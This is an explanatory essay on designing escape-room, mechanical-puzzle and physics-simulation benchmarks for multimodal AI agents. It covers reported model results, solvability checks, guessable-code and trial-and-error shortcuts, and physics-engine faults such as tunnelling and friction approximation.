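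Gemini 3 Pro escaped from 100%, 73% and 27% of the rooms at the three ordinary levels. A system that used GPT-4o for images and a related model for sound escaped from 91%, 82% and 45%. In total, Gemini escaped from 22 of the 33 rooms and the GPT-4o system from 24, a difference too small to rank them. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, escaped from 10. In the timed rooms, the GPT-4o system averaged 68% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%.

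The GPT-4o system acted on the misleading recorder's irrelevant numbers every time it heard them, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 22% of the time. Yet each escaped from 7 of the 11 Difficulty-3 rooms that had the extra recorder. In the 11 rooms without it, the GPT-4o system escaped from 5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 3. A distraction shouldn't make a room easier, so the rooms probably differed in other ways, or the sets are too small to show the effect. The GPT-4o system's escapes also suggest that a wrong code set it back by little more than a few steps.

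In a cleaner comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same Difficulty-1 rooms with and without a sound at the exit, such as wind, that grew louder as the agent approached. With the sound on, agents generally took shorter paths and reached the exit area sooner. Because only the sound changed, this is good evidence that the models used it to navigate.

Intent-outcome consistency was higher than in 2025, at 54% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for the GPT-4o system. However, the rooms, step limits and interactions had changed, so the increase doesn't reliably measure progress. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored 28% even though none of its grabs at that level succeeded, so the measure must have covered more than successful grabs, perhaps including attempts to switch on recorders.

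Newer models can handle at least some puzzles of this kind when they don't have to see or steer. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (derekjames, 2026) describes a home-made text game with ten rooms, one of which rotates when the player turns a crank elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 solved the game, which requires the player to collect three keys and use them correctly on the last door. This is one person's small test, but it makes me doubt that a current model would have much trouble with the logic of a three-step chain. Any remaining difficulty in EscapeCraft would more likely come from searching and aiming.

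### What a locked door tests

To succeed in these rooms, an agent has to search the right places, remember a locked box after leaving it, and infer that a number on a note opens that box. A robot looking for a fuse in an unfamiliar house would need the same abilities.

The puzzles in these rooms depend very little on physics. In EscapeCraft, the key opens the door because the prop chain pairs the two, and the builder could have paired any other object with the door instead. The agent never has to fit the key into the lock or turn it, and doubling the mass of every object wouldn't change the solution. Furniture can block the agent's way, but collisions are never part of the puzzle. VisEscape doesn't use a physics engine, because a table of states and permitted changes determines the result of every action. Adding physical detail to the simulator wouldn't change this unless the solution depended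 on that detail.

Lim and colleagues' results with captions support this reading. When they replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-4o's success rate barely changed, going from 13% to 10% without hints and from 95% to 98% with them. Puzzles that a model can solve about as often from a few sentences per view as from images probably don't depend much on exact shapes or distances.

I think knowing what keys do, or that small things tend to be in drawers, counts as knowledge of the physical world. But it is knowledge about what objects are for, which a model can learn from text and use without predicting how anything will move. Success in an escape room is therefore weak evidence of physical understanding, though the room can serve as a control for a puzzle that does test it, such as the one with the plank and the heavy box.

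Most of these rooms are small, which limits them even as tests of search. *MineExplorer* (2026), which tests exploration in the game Minecraft, criticises MM-Escape and similar benchmarks for using only compact scenes. The 11 scenes of *EmbodiedExploreGym* are broader and include connected indoor and outdoor areas.

### Finding the faults in a room

Even a capable agent fails in an unsolvable room. A short program can check whether the chain can be completed. It starts with everything the agent can get without unlocking anything, adds whatever those items unlock, and repeats until it finds nothing new. In the example room, it finds the code on the note, then the key in the box that the code opens, and then reaches the door. If the builder had locked the key in a box that only that key opens, the program would stop before reaching the door.

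This check misses problems with the finished 3D room, such as a note that has ended up behind a sofa, so someone also has to play it. Wang and colleagues' human testers escaped from all 43 single rooms, so those rooms are solvable. Human results can also show which part of a room may be flawed. Four people tried each VisEscape room, and in room 17 only one escaped, although the four completed 97% of its checkpoints on average, so the others evidently got stuck near the end. The last step may just be hard, but a builder should check whether its clue is ambiguous or the game rejects a reasonable answer. This is especially worthwhile when a language model has helped draft the game logic, as it did for Lim and colleagues, even though they then reviewed the logic by hand.

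Clues can also fail by allowing more than one answer. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of 40 original picture puzzles, sensibly requires that the evidence on the page determine a unique answer, without guessing or outside hints. It also requires that a solver can't guess the answer from one local clue or from the puzzle's theme.

If a code is easy to guess, an agent can pass without solving the puzzle. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so an agent that spends 100 steps trying different ones has a 1% chance of success. But if the agent already knows that the code uses four particular digits, all different, only 24 arrangements are possible, and an agent with VisEscape's limit of 300 steps can try them all. Lim and colleagues classed as brute force 70% of the codes that LLaVA-v1.6-34B entered, compared with 1% for GPT-4o and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LLaVA never opened a code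 lock, but a more systematic agent might do better by guessing.

The simplest way to detect a guessable code is to delete the clue and run the same agents again. If they still open the lock more often than chance allows, they can work out the code without the clue. The builder can also check the log of each successful episode to see whether the agent had seen the clue before it entered the code. Limiting the number of attempts, or making each wrong one use up several steps, discourages guessing.

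Familiar game conventions are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues tell the models that they are in an escape game and that a locked door probably means they should look for keys or passwords. The harness then specifies the kind of item each lock needs. Together, these hints leave the models much less to infer. Generating new rooms should keep models from memorising layouts, as Wang and colleagues argue, but every new room still follows the same conventions.

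Builders can test for this by deliberately breaking a convention. In a 2D game from *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), a panel shows which key opens each coloured door, so the agent has to consult the panel instead of assuming that the colours match. The hardest escape rooms in *VirtualEnv* (2026), a simulation platform, similarly pair a true clue with a misleading one. A builder could make two versions of the key-and-door room, each with a red key, a blue key and a note saying which one opens the red door. The note would name the red key in one version and the blue key in the other. An agent that reads and uses the note should do about equally well in both, while one that relies on matching colours will tend to try the wrong key first when the note names the blue key.

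## Writing puzzles that shape, contact and gravity decide

In a mechanical puzzle, the shapes and weights of the objects determine which moves are possible, whereas a key in an escape room opens a door because the builder paired the two. A burr puzzle, also known as a Kongming or Luban lock, consists of notched wooden bars that hold together without glue. Each bar blocks some of the others, and often one bar, called the key, has to slide out before anything else can move. These constraints follow from where the notches are, so the builder doesn't write them down as rules. Moving one notch could change the solution or make the puzzle unsolvable.

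Early moves also limit later ones. A piece placed in the corner of a box may leave a gap that no remaining piece fits. The agent can usually take that piece out again in a few steps, but it can't mend a broken pane of glass, and blocks from a fallen tower may land out of reach. Being able to predict such results should therefore help an agent, which was hardly true in the escape rooms. *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, notes that disentanglement puzzles are hard even for motion planning software, which computes collision-free paths.

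### Three blocks and an edge

A stack of blocks stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of all the blocks above lies over the area where they rest on the block below. Suppose three blocks, each 20 cm long, weigh 1, 2 and 3 kg. The task fixes the three positions, and the agent decides which block goes where. The bottom block is centred at 0 cm, so its right end is at 10 cm. The middle block is centred at 6 cm and the top block at 13 cm.

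The middle block reaches to 16 cm, so the top block can't tip off it. The upper two blocks could still tip off the bottom one together. They stay up if their shared centre of mass is to the left of the bottom block's end:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{6\,m_{\text{middle}} + 13\,m_{\text{top}}}{m_{\text{middle}} + m_{\text{top}}} < 10 \text{ cm}.$$

| Bottom | Middle | Top | Centre of mass of the upper two | Result |
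|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 2 kg | 1 kg | 8.3 cm | Stands |
| 2 kg | 3 kg | 1 kg | 7.8 cm | Stands |
| 1 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg | 8.8 cm | Stands |
| 3 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg | 10.7 cm | Falls |
| 2 kg | 1 kg | 3 kg | 11.3 cm | Falls |
| 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 10.2 cm | Falls |

The stack stands whenever the middle block is heavier than the top one. One stack with the 3 kg block at the bottom falls and one with the 1 kg block there stands, so the usual advice to put the heaviest block at the bottom doesn't reliably predict the result. A puzzle designer could use those two stacks to distinguish an agent that predicts the balance from one that follows the advice. The last stack in the table is a poor test because it fails by only 2 mm, and a clumsy placement might shift a block by more than that.

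The order of placement can matter too. Suppose the blocks weigh the same and the middle one has to be centred at 12 cm. The stack stands if the third block sits on top as a counterweight, centred at 4 cm, because the shared centre of mass of the two blocks is then at 8 cm. But the middle block falls without the counterweight, so the agent has to prop up the overhanging end, add the counterweight and then remove the prop, which a picture of the finished stack wouldn't show.

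### CHAIN: locks and packed boxes

CHAIN, the benchmark in *From Perception to Action*, has 109 levels: 32 interlocking puzzles and 77 packing puzzles. The interlocking puzzles come from Puzzlemaster, a puzzle retailer. CHAIN's makers kept those that require steps in a particular order, can be simulated reliably, and have a useful difficulty for testing models. Two expert puzzlers solved every candidate, and their average time set its difficulty rating: easy for less than 5 minutes, medium for 5 to 15, and hard for longer. The interlocking puzzles range from about six pieces to more than thirty.

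A program generates the packing puzzles. The agent has to fill a box exactly, using pieces made of small cubes joined face to face. An easy box might measure 2 × 2 × 3 cubes and a hard one 3 × 3 × 4.

At each step the agent receives the goal, images from several viewpoints and a record of its last five turns. Every piece has its own colour, and the agent names the colour of the piece it wants to move. The software carries out the move, so the agent doesn't have to aim or steer, and a failure is more likely to reflect difficulty with the puzzle itself. Each level has a limit of between 30 and 60 steps.

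The table gives the number of levels that three of the models solved.

| | Locks (32) | Easy boxes (10) | Medium boxes (20) | Hard boxes (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

None of the 16 models in the main comparison solved more than one lock. Many couldn't find the first bar to move, even when they could see part of the lock's interior, and tried pieces more or less at random. The experts' times don't prove that a person could solve the locks through the same images and commands, because the experts tried the candidates before CHAIN's simulated versions existed. The largest locks may also be unfair, because removing more than thirty pieces one at a time uses at least half of even a 60-step limit. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why the best models solved only one of the ten easy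 locks.

In the packing puzzles, models tended to place whichever piece fitted. That works in a small box, but in one failed run the agent began with a tall column and had to fit the later pieces around it. It took some pieces out and tried again, but the remaining space never matched the last piece. CHAIN describes these levels as also testing stability under gravity, but success requires only that the pieces fill the box, so the levels probably test shape far more than balance.

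These results date from February 2026, and newer models do much better on similar puzzles. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 44 difficult tasks. The tasks include solving a burr puzzle whose notches appear only on a drawing in the scene, packing an opaque box when some of the pieces are mirror-image decoys, and copying a sculpture on a tilting plate using counterweights. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 41 of the 44, and connection errors cut short the other three runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 29, while the other seven models averaged 26% of the tasks. SpaceAct agents get up to 100 turns and a picture of every collision, so their scores aren't directly comparable with CHAIN's.

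### Embodied Playground: the same puzzles with robot arms

The same models do far worse when they have to operate a robot as well. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Playground*, offer 410 environments, each of which pairs a task with a robot body. The agent writes and runs programs that control the robot's joints and grippers. Chen and colleagues tested two models on a selection of 100 environments in five groups:

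- In Launch, two arms aim and fire a spring launcher with limited ammunition. Some targets can be hit only indirectly, with dominoes, rolling objects or a collapsing roof.
- In Tower, the robot solves the Tower of Hanoi, moving rings between pegs without ever putting a larger ring on a smaller one.
- In Lock, it assembles or takes apart a six-piece burr puzzle, or just inserts or removes the key and sometimes one bar.
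- In Cube, it turns the layers of a Rubik's cube or a smaller 2 × 2 version.
- In Home, it does household jobs such as shelving books or stopping a rolling orange.

These groups depend on mechanics to different degrees. In Launch and Lock, physics determines what works. The ring rule in Tower is only a convention, since a large ring would rest stably on a small one, and the sequence of moves is a textbook exercise that was probably in every current model's training data. Tower adds the physical handling of the rings to that exercise.

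An evaluator separately checks the goal, the rules and the physical validity of each episode. In Tower, the rings must end up in the required arrangement, every move must have been legal, and the rings must be properly seated and stay still for one second. An agent also fails if objects pass too far into each other, which simulated objects sometimes do under force. Without that check, an agent could "solve" a burr puzzle by forcing one bar through another. A violation counts for the rest of the episode, even if the agent later corrects it. In Launch scenes with protected targets, the evaluator waits at least three seconds after the last required hit, in case a damaged structure falls on a protected target.

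Each environment has four starting conditions, which differ in features such as spring stiffness or lighting. The table shows how many conditions each model passed within two attempts.

| | Conditions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 136 | 35 | 36 |
| Tower | 84 | 35 | 55 |
| Lock | 64 | 9 | 20 |
| Cube | 48 | 1 | 5 |
| Home | 68 | 11 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues weight the five groups equally and report overall scores of 19.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 35.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The counts in the table give 31.7% for Opus, so some of the published figures for Opus must be wrong. The two models are also hard to compare because GPT-6 Astra had access to simulator data, such as the exact positions of objects, and it is unclear whether Opus did.

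The low scores are weak evidence of poor physical reasoning. Chen and colleagues audited GPT-6 Astra's 645 failed attempts and found that 574 (89%) involved a rule or numerical limit that the agent hadn't been fully told about. In Lock, for example, 97 of the 115 failed attempts involved forbidden or excessive contact, and the agent didn't know the exact threshold.

How the agent had to handle the pieces also mattered a great deal. With a simple gripper, GPT-6 Astra passed 10 of 20 conditions on standard Tower boards, some of which need 31 moves. It passed only 3 of 32 with a robot hand, on boards that need at most three moves. The two sets of boards aren't matched, but poor planning is unlikely to explain the failures with the hand, since the agent can plan 31 moves.

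### BuilderBench: learning to build by experiment

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) tests whether an agent can discover how to build each of 51 target structures. The agent receives target positions for a set of 4 cm cubes and controls a simulated arm that can pick up and place them. It may try over several episodes and keep notes between them.

One of the simplest tasks is to build a T from one cube with two cubes side by side on top. The centre of each upper cube has to be 2 cm from the middle of the base, which is exactly where the base ends, so the first cube placed there tends to slide off. Turning the base by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle and both upper cubes have their centres safely over it. In another task, two cubes have to be in mid-air, one above the other, so the agent has to stack them, grip both at once and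 hold them up. A leaning tower of seven cubes needs counterweights and temporary supports, much like the overhanging block described above.

Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with one run per task. Agents that kept notes over three episodes solved more than 90% of the 23 easy tasks, which mostly involve picking up cubes and putting them down in a sensible order. Almost every agent scored zero on the 27 hard tasks, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with notes, solved two.

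The agents' notes help explain the failures. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach follow Claude Opus 4.6 through four hard tasks. On the T, it kept placing the upper cubes the same way and eventually concluded that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. It mentioned "angling" a cube but dismissed the idea as unlikely to work. On the mid-air task, it guessed that an invisible platform would hold the cubes, even though a cube had already dropped to the floor at that spot.

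Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is exploration, both in physical experiments and in thinking up new plans. The second part fits the T better, because the agent knew the size of the cubes and all the target positions and could have worked out the rotation without touching anything. An agent that fails to do so may be poor at geometry rather than reluctant to experiment.

The agents also received coordinates as text instead of images. Ghugare and colleagues reply that the same agents built easy structures with up to nine cubes, which suggests they understood the physics to some extent. But easy structures require little understanding of physics, so the agents may still have had trouble picturing the scene. All three models are now several versions old.

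An agent has to experiment when it can't see an important property. In *PhysMem* (2026), a robot stacks five irregular stones whose best order depends on properties that aren't obvious by sight. Putting the fifth stone on the tower earns 5 points and knocking three down loses 6, so the robot has to decide whether another attempt is worth the risk.

### Making sure that a solution exists

A builder can check an escape room by following its list of locks and keys, but has to check a mechanical puzzle's geometry and often its physics.

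CHAIN's generator runs a solver on every packing puzzle. The solver lists all the positions and rotations in which each piece fits in the box, then searches for a combination that uses every piece once and fills every cell once. This is an exact cover problem. The arrangement it finds may be impossible to assemble because two pieces hook around each other, so the generator can also work backwards from the full box. It slides out any piece that is free to move, repeats until the box is empty, and reverses the order to get assembly instructions. It doesn't need to try different orders, since removing one piece never blocks another.

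As printed, however, this check counts a piece as removable if it can move by a single cell. Once the box is partly empty, a piece might shift one cell into a hole and then get stuck, so the check could approve a puzzle that nobody can assemble. A safer version would confirm that the piece can move all the way out of the box.

For irregular objects, builders can use the physics engine to determine the answer. Hong and colleagues created their stacking questions by simulating every order of two or three household objects. They let each stack settle for 60 steps, then checked that the upper object was higher than the lower one, overlapped it when seen from above, and leaned by less than about 26 degrees. With this method, builders don't have to calculate centres of mass by hand, but the limits are loose. An object leaning at 20 degrees counts as stable, and one that topples slowly might still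 be upright after 60 steps.

The most convincing evidence that a puzzle can be solved is a complete solution that works in the finished simulation. Shi and colleagues replay a scripted solution for their continuous-movement tasks and use search programs to find the shortest solution to puzzles with separate moves. Chen and colleagues had 100 Launch scenes and chose from the 80 that already had a recorded success. Ghugare and colleagues built most of their structures by hand, using the same commands as the agents, but deliberately included a few that they couldn't build themselves. It would be impressive if an agent built one of those, but they shouldn't count toward a success rate because an agent may fail only because the structure is impossible to build.

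### Setting the difficulty

The experts' solving times are a poor guide to which puzzles models fail to solve. The experts solved all of CHAIN's easy locks and easy boxes in less than five minutes, but GPT-5.2 solved every easy box and only one in ten of the easy locks. For hard boxes, CHAIN's generator also requires the solver to search through a minimum number of possibilities, which at least ensures that each puzzle has many wrong turns.

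Chen and colleagues calculate difficulty from the task itself. A full lock counts as harder than a key alone, for instance, and a robot hand as harder than a gripper. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on any model's results, but the weights are guesses. GPT-6 Astra did better on the harder half of the Home tasks than on the easier half.

### Passing by trial and error

An agent can solve some mechanical puzzles just by trying every move. Suppose a burr puzzle has six bars, the agent can try sliding each bar in six directions, and each bar comes out in a single slide. The agent needs at most 36 tries to remove the first bar, 30 for the second, and so on, for a total of 120 tries before only one bar is left. It would usually need far fewer, because each bar it removes gives the others more room to move. With a generous move limit and no penalty for blocked moves, an agent could take the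 puzzle apart without understanding how the notches fit together.

Shi and colleagues therefore ran two crude programs on their tasks. One chose random legal actions and solved 3 of the 44 tasks. The other always took the step that made the most immediate progress, and solved 2 of the 29 tasks they ran it on. These results suggest that neither strategy works often, although the two weakest language models solved no more tasks than the random program.

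In another test, the three strongest models attempted five tasks with text feedback but no images. On three of the tasks, which included passing a shape through holes in walls and guiding a ring along a wire, success fell only from 8 of 9 runs to 7, because the models could find the obstacles by bumping into them. On the other two, a sliding-block puzzle and a balance with counterweights, success fell from 5 of 6 runs to 1, because a single collision reveals little about the whole arrangement.

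An agent that bumps into things can still be reasoning. In a SpaceAct task with a spiral wire hidden behind a screen, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max both used collisions to work out where the wire ran. Opus finished after 15 collisions, while Qwen had 93 and never finished, partly because it misread the direction of a slope. Shi and colleagues would have missed much of this difference if they had recorded only whether each agent used trial and error.

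*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) uses a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which each moving part may be stuck or free depending on the positions of the others. The simulated version keeps these dependencies but gives no visual clue to them, so the agent can only try the parts and remember what happened. The simulation is therefore a good test of learning from experience, but a poor test of whether the agent understands shapes.

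CHAIN's results give some evidence that GPT-5.2 did not solve levels by blind trial and error. On the levels it solved, it used an average of only 1.4 steps more than the shortest solution. But when it had to give a complete solution from a single image, it filled 7 boxes, compared with 24 when it received feedback. Feedback probably helped it correct its plans, but the single-image test also removed the other viewpoints, so the size of feedback's benefit is uncertain.

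The builder can also make the agent commit to an answer before it gets any feedback. In the three-block task, the agent could name the full order first and then see whether the stack stands. Three of the six orders work, so a random guess succeeds half the time. An agent that guesses on five different stacks of this kind has about a 3% chance of getting them all right.

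## Setting up the physics

Whether a simulated stack of blocks falls depends on what the simulator computes. Some simulators work out the forces at every point of contact, while others only record that one block is "on" another. Benchmark designers have to decide how much physics to simulate. More detail allows more kinds of puzzle, but it takes more tuning and gives the simulation more ways to go wrong.

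### How much physics to simulate

The table compares four levels of detail. VirtualEnv, whose escape rooms appeared earlier, runs on Unreal Engine 5, a video-game engine. ESI-Bench uses OmniGibson, a household simulator from Stanford's BEHAVIOR project that runs on PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. MuJoCo is another physics engine, common in robotics research.

| Level of detail | Example | Puzzles it allows | What it can't test |
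|---|---|---|---|
| Objects change state by rule | VirtualEnv's escape rooms | Finding keys, opening boxes, combining clues | Whether a push, lift or stack would work |
| Objects attach to the hand | OmniGibson with assisted or sticky grasping | Fetching, stacking, moving obstacles | Whether the agent can keep a firm grip |
| Rigid bodies with friction and contact | MuJoCo | Sliding, tipping, levers, interlocking blocks | Pouring or folding |
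| Joints, liquids and cloth | OmniGibson with PhysX's full range | Filling a jug, pulling a cloth off a key | Breaking or tearing, unless the builder adds a rule for it |

The levels overlap. MuJoCo also simulates hinges and some soft objects, for instance, and one room can mix several levels.

In *VirtualEnv*, agents give high-level commands, and a scene graph records the objects in a room and how they relate to each other. If a builder types "put a key inside the box", a multimodal model turns the request into edits to the graph. The software then compares the graph with the rendered room and flags any mismatch. Unreal Engine can simulate moving and deforming objects, but solving these escape rooms, like those in EscapeCraft, probably depends very little on physics.

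OmniGibson would be a better choice than VirtualEnv for a puzzle about balance, because its agents can control a robot's joints as well as give high-level commands. This holds even though VirtualEnv has more realistic graphics. In a survey of 31 people, VirtualEnv scored 4.46 out of 5 for visual realism, against 3.35 for OmniGibson and 2.99 for AI2-THOR.

The *ManipulationRobot* page of BEHAVIOR's OmniGibson documentation defines three ways of holding an object. In "physical" grasping, the default, the robot relies on finger force and friction. In "assisted" grasping, an object between the fingers attaches to the gripper once two fingers touch it. In "sticky" grasping, one finger is enough, so an agent could lift a plate lying flat on a table just by touching it.

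*Embodiments*, which covers an older version of BEHAVIOR, explains that grasping is one of the hardest parts of physical interaction, and that the simpler grasping modes let researchers study planning or perception. In that version, the attachment between hand and object breaks if a large force pulls the object away, so an agent may not be able to pull open a jammed drawer with a fingertip.

For the puzzle with the plank and the heavy box, attaching the plank to the agent's hand would be a sensible shortcut. The agent would still have to use the plank as a lever, but couldn't fail by dropping it.

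At the most detailed level, PhysX can simulate several kinds of material together, including soft bodies, cloth, particles and fluids, according to NVIDIA. Hong and colleagues say that OmniGibson uses particles for liquids but stores other properties as states, such as whether an appliance is on. Even a detailed simulator therefore runs partly on rules, and the builder has to check whether the physics or the rules determine the solution to the puzzle.

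### One step of a physics engine

A rigid-body engine treats objects as solid shapes and moves the room forward in small steps of time. NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals* gives a default of 60 steps per second for Isaac Sim, the robot simulator underneath OmniGibson. Suppose that a 10 kg box stands on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and an agent pushes it sideways near its base with a force of 60 newtons (N). One step then goes as follows:

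1. The engine adds up the known forces, which are the 60 N push and the box's weight of 98 N.
2. It looks for contacts. A quick test rules out pairs of objects that are too far apart to touch, and a slower one finds the points where the remaining pairs meet. A box flat on the floor can have four such points.
3. It solves for the contact forces. The floor has to push up with 98 N to keep the box from sinking. Friction can be at most 0.4 × 98 = 39 N, which is less than the push, so the box slides and friction opposes it with the full 39 N.
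4. It updates the velocity and then the position. The remaining 21 N accelerates the box at 2.1 m/s², so after one step the box is moving at 3.5 cm/s and has travelled about 0.6 mm.

After 60 such steps, the box is moving at about 2.1 m/s and has travelled roughly a metre. If the agent had pushed with only 30 N, friction would have matched the push and the box would not have moved.

MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the engine's manual on its mathematics, describes the same process in 26 stages. MuJoCo finds the contacts before it adds up the forces, but the calculation has the same parts. For a whole room, the equation is

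$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\mathsf{T}} f.$$

Here $v$ contains the velocities of all the objects and joints, and $M$ describes how strongly they resist acceleration. The term $c$ contains gravity and the effects of rotation, and $\tau$ contains the forces from motors, springs and outside pushes. The vector $f$ contains the contact forces, which $J^{\mathsf{T}}$ converts into their effects on each object.

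Finding $f$ is the hard part because contacts affect one another. Pushing the bottom box of a stack changes the force at every contact above it. PhysX goes through all the contacts and joints repeatedly, correcting the forces each time. By default it makes four passes for position and one for velocity, and more passes make the result more accurate (NVIDIA, *Simulation*). MuJoCo instead lets objects sink into each other slightly, as real materials do when they deform. This turns the problem into one with a single best answer, which MuJoCo can find quickly.

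Isaac Sim is starting to offer both engines. According to NVIDIA's *Release notes* for version 6.2, PhysX is still the default, but builders can switch to Newton, an open-source engine that includes a version of MuJoCo. NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend* describes the Newton option as experimental.

### Passing through a wall

An engine that only checks where objects are at each step can miss a collision between steps, a fault called tunnelling. An object reaches 5 m/s after falling only 1.3 m, and at 60 steps per second it then travels 8.3 cm per step. It can be in front of a 2 cm wall at one step and behind it at the next, without the engine detecting a collision.

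An object of length $d$ can skip a wall of thickness $w$ whenever

$$v\,\Delta t > d + w,$$

where $v$ is its speed and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. For a 1 cm marble and a 2 cm wall, the right-hand side is 3 cm. The marble skips the wall from about 64% of starting distances, so a builder who tests one throw may see it bounce off and conclude that the wall is solid. Shorter steps would solve the problem, but the engine would need at least 167 of them per second.

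As a safety margin, PhysX starts to generate contacts when two shapes come within a set distance, 4 cm by default, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. But if the front of the marble is 5 cm from the wall, it is still outside that margin, and the next step puts the whole marble 3 mm beyond the far side.

The more reliable solution is to check the object's path as well as its position, which NVIDIA calls continuous collision detection. The builder has to turn it on separately for the scene, for the kinds of objects that may collide, and for the moving object. NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration* gives example settings for tasks with a lot of contact, with continuous collision detection turned off. The example runs at 120 steps per second, so the marble still moves 4.2 cm per step and can pass through the wall.

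PhysX has three kinds of path check, each with its own weakness:

- The standard check moves an object to its first impact and, by default, discards the rest of that step's time. Paper-thin objects can lose so much time this way that they visibly lag behind the rest of the room.
- A cheaper version widens the contact margin of fast objects. It also catches fast rotation, which the standard check misses, but it can fail when a collision speeds an object up during the same step. Builders can combine it with the standard check.
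- The simplest version tests a single line from the centre of the object. A small object can still escape if that line passes through a gap, and NVIDIA's own example of such a gap is the keyhole of a door.

MuJoCo's manual uses the same abbreviation, CCD, for *convex* collision detection, which finds contacts between shapes at a single moment, so turning it on doesn't prevent tunnelling.

Tunnelling can help or hurt an agent. A block thrown at a locked cabinet might end up inside it, and a ball dropped correctly into a cup might fall through the bottom. To check for it before testing any agents, the builder can fire the smallest object in the room at the thinnest wall, at the highest speed an agent could produce, from many slightly different distances.

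### Sliding or tipping

A tall box gives a good test of physical prediction, because it may slide or tip depending on where the agent pushes it. Let the box have mass $m$ and half-width $b$, and let the agent push it sideways at height $h$ with a slowly increasing force. The box slides when the force exceeds the maximum friction. It tips over its far bottom edge when the turning effect of the push exceeds that of the box's weight. The forces needed are

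$$F_{\text{slide}} = \mu m g, \qquad F_{\text{tip}} = \frac{m g b}{h},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Whichever force is smaller determines what happens. The box slides if $\mu h < b$ and tips if $\mu h > b$.

With $b$ = 0.2 m and $\mu$ = 0.4, the box switches from sliding to tipping at $h$ = 0.5 m. Sliding a 10 kg box takes 39 N at any push height. At 0.3 m, tipping it would take 65 N, so it slides. At 0.8 m, tipping takes about 25 N, so it tips before it can slide. The mass cancels out of the comparison, so an agent can't get the answer right by assuming that heavy boxes are stable.

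In the key-and-door room, the key could lie behind such a box, in a space too narrow to reach from the side. Pushing the box low moves it out of the way, but pushing it high knocks it down on top of the key. The puzzle only works if the agent can choose the height of the push, which a command such as "push the box" would not allow.

The builder can also use this box to test the engine, by having a script push it at several heights and comparing the results with the formula. Errors can come from the way an engine limits friction. In reality the limit is the same in every direction along the floor, so the allowed forces form a cone when drawn as a diagram. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* explains that Genesis, another physics engine, replaces the cone with a pyramid, which makes friction depend slightly on direction. But if the pyramid has four sides and fits inside the cone, friction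 is 29% weaker in the directions midway between its corners, and a box pushed in one of those directions would slide at any height up to 0.71 m instead of 0.5 m. Isaac Sim's version of MuJoCo lets the builder choose between the pyramid and a rounded cone.

### Faults that change the result

Some overlap between objects is normal in both PhysX and MuJoCo, but too much allows impossible moves, such as forcing one bar of a burr puzzle through another, and can also ruin a correct move. In *Strange phenomena occur with SDF collisions*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a plate that sank into the ground as it landed, even with the path check on. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 5.1 describe a new solver option meant to reduce how often grippers sink into objects.

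The obvious check is to record the deepest overlap between objects at every step and reject episodes that exceed a limit, much as Embodied Playground does. The limit has to allow for the overlap that the engine normally permits when objects touch. A builder can find a reasonable value by measuring how much overlap a scripted solution produces.

If objects overlap at the start of an episode, the engine pushes them apart, sometimes hard enough to scatter them before the agent acts. Hong and colleagues therefore test for overlaps before placing an object. They then let the room settle, check that everything is stable and visible, and discard any room that fails.

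An object's collision shape can also differ from its visible shape. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces a detailed 3D model with its convex hull, the shape shrink-wrap would form if pulled tight around it, but still draws the original. The agent would see an open cup that the engine treated as solid. The notches in a burr puzzle would also be filled in, making the puzzle impossible. To prevent this, the builder has to make the object from several convex pieces. MuJoCo's viewer can display the hulls, which makes the error easy to spot.

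NVIDIA warns that jitter (small, unwanted shaking) is likely when the length of the time step varies, as it does if a simulator matches its steps to a real clock. Stacks are especially vulnerable. The default contact method in PhysX may generate fewer contacts than the older one, which can make tall stacks less stable if the solver makes too few passes. A tower that an agent built correctly could then shake apart. To rule this out, the benchmark's designer can place the finished tower by script, leave it alone for longer than an episode lasts, and see whether it moves.

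An object can also appear to move when it is still. NVIDIA's documentation describes a weight that a spring-like motor holds up against gravity. With the newer of PhysX's two solvers and its default settings, the weight's reported velocity never reaches zero, even after it settles. A success condition that requires zero velocity might therefore never be met. It is safer to compare the object's positions over a second or so.

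Sticky grasping lets an agent pick up things it never properly held, while friction-based grasping can make it drop things that a real robot would hold. In *Stable grasping in Isaac Sim*, a user reports that an object slipped from the gripper whenever the gripper moved slightly faster, even with a friction coefficient of 10, though the real gripper held the same object firmly. In an older thread, *Grasping issues*, a gripper strong enough to open a cabinet made a mug spin or shoot away, and one gentle enough for the mug couldn't open the cabinet. We can't tell from these individual complaints how common the problems are, but either one would make a competent agent look clumsy.

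NVIDIA's *Simulate Grasp Physics*, a specification for 3D objects, requires a test in the running simulation before an object counts as graspable. A benchmark builder can do the same by having a script grip, lift and carry every object at the speeds an agent will use. The script should also try to lift each object with a single finger. This should fail unless the builder has chosen sticky grasping.

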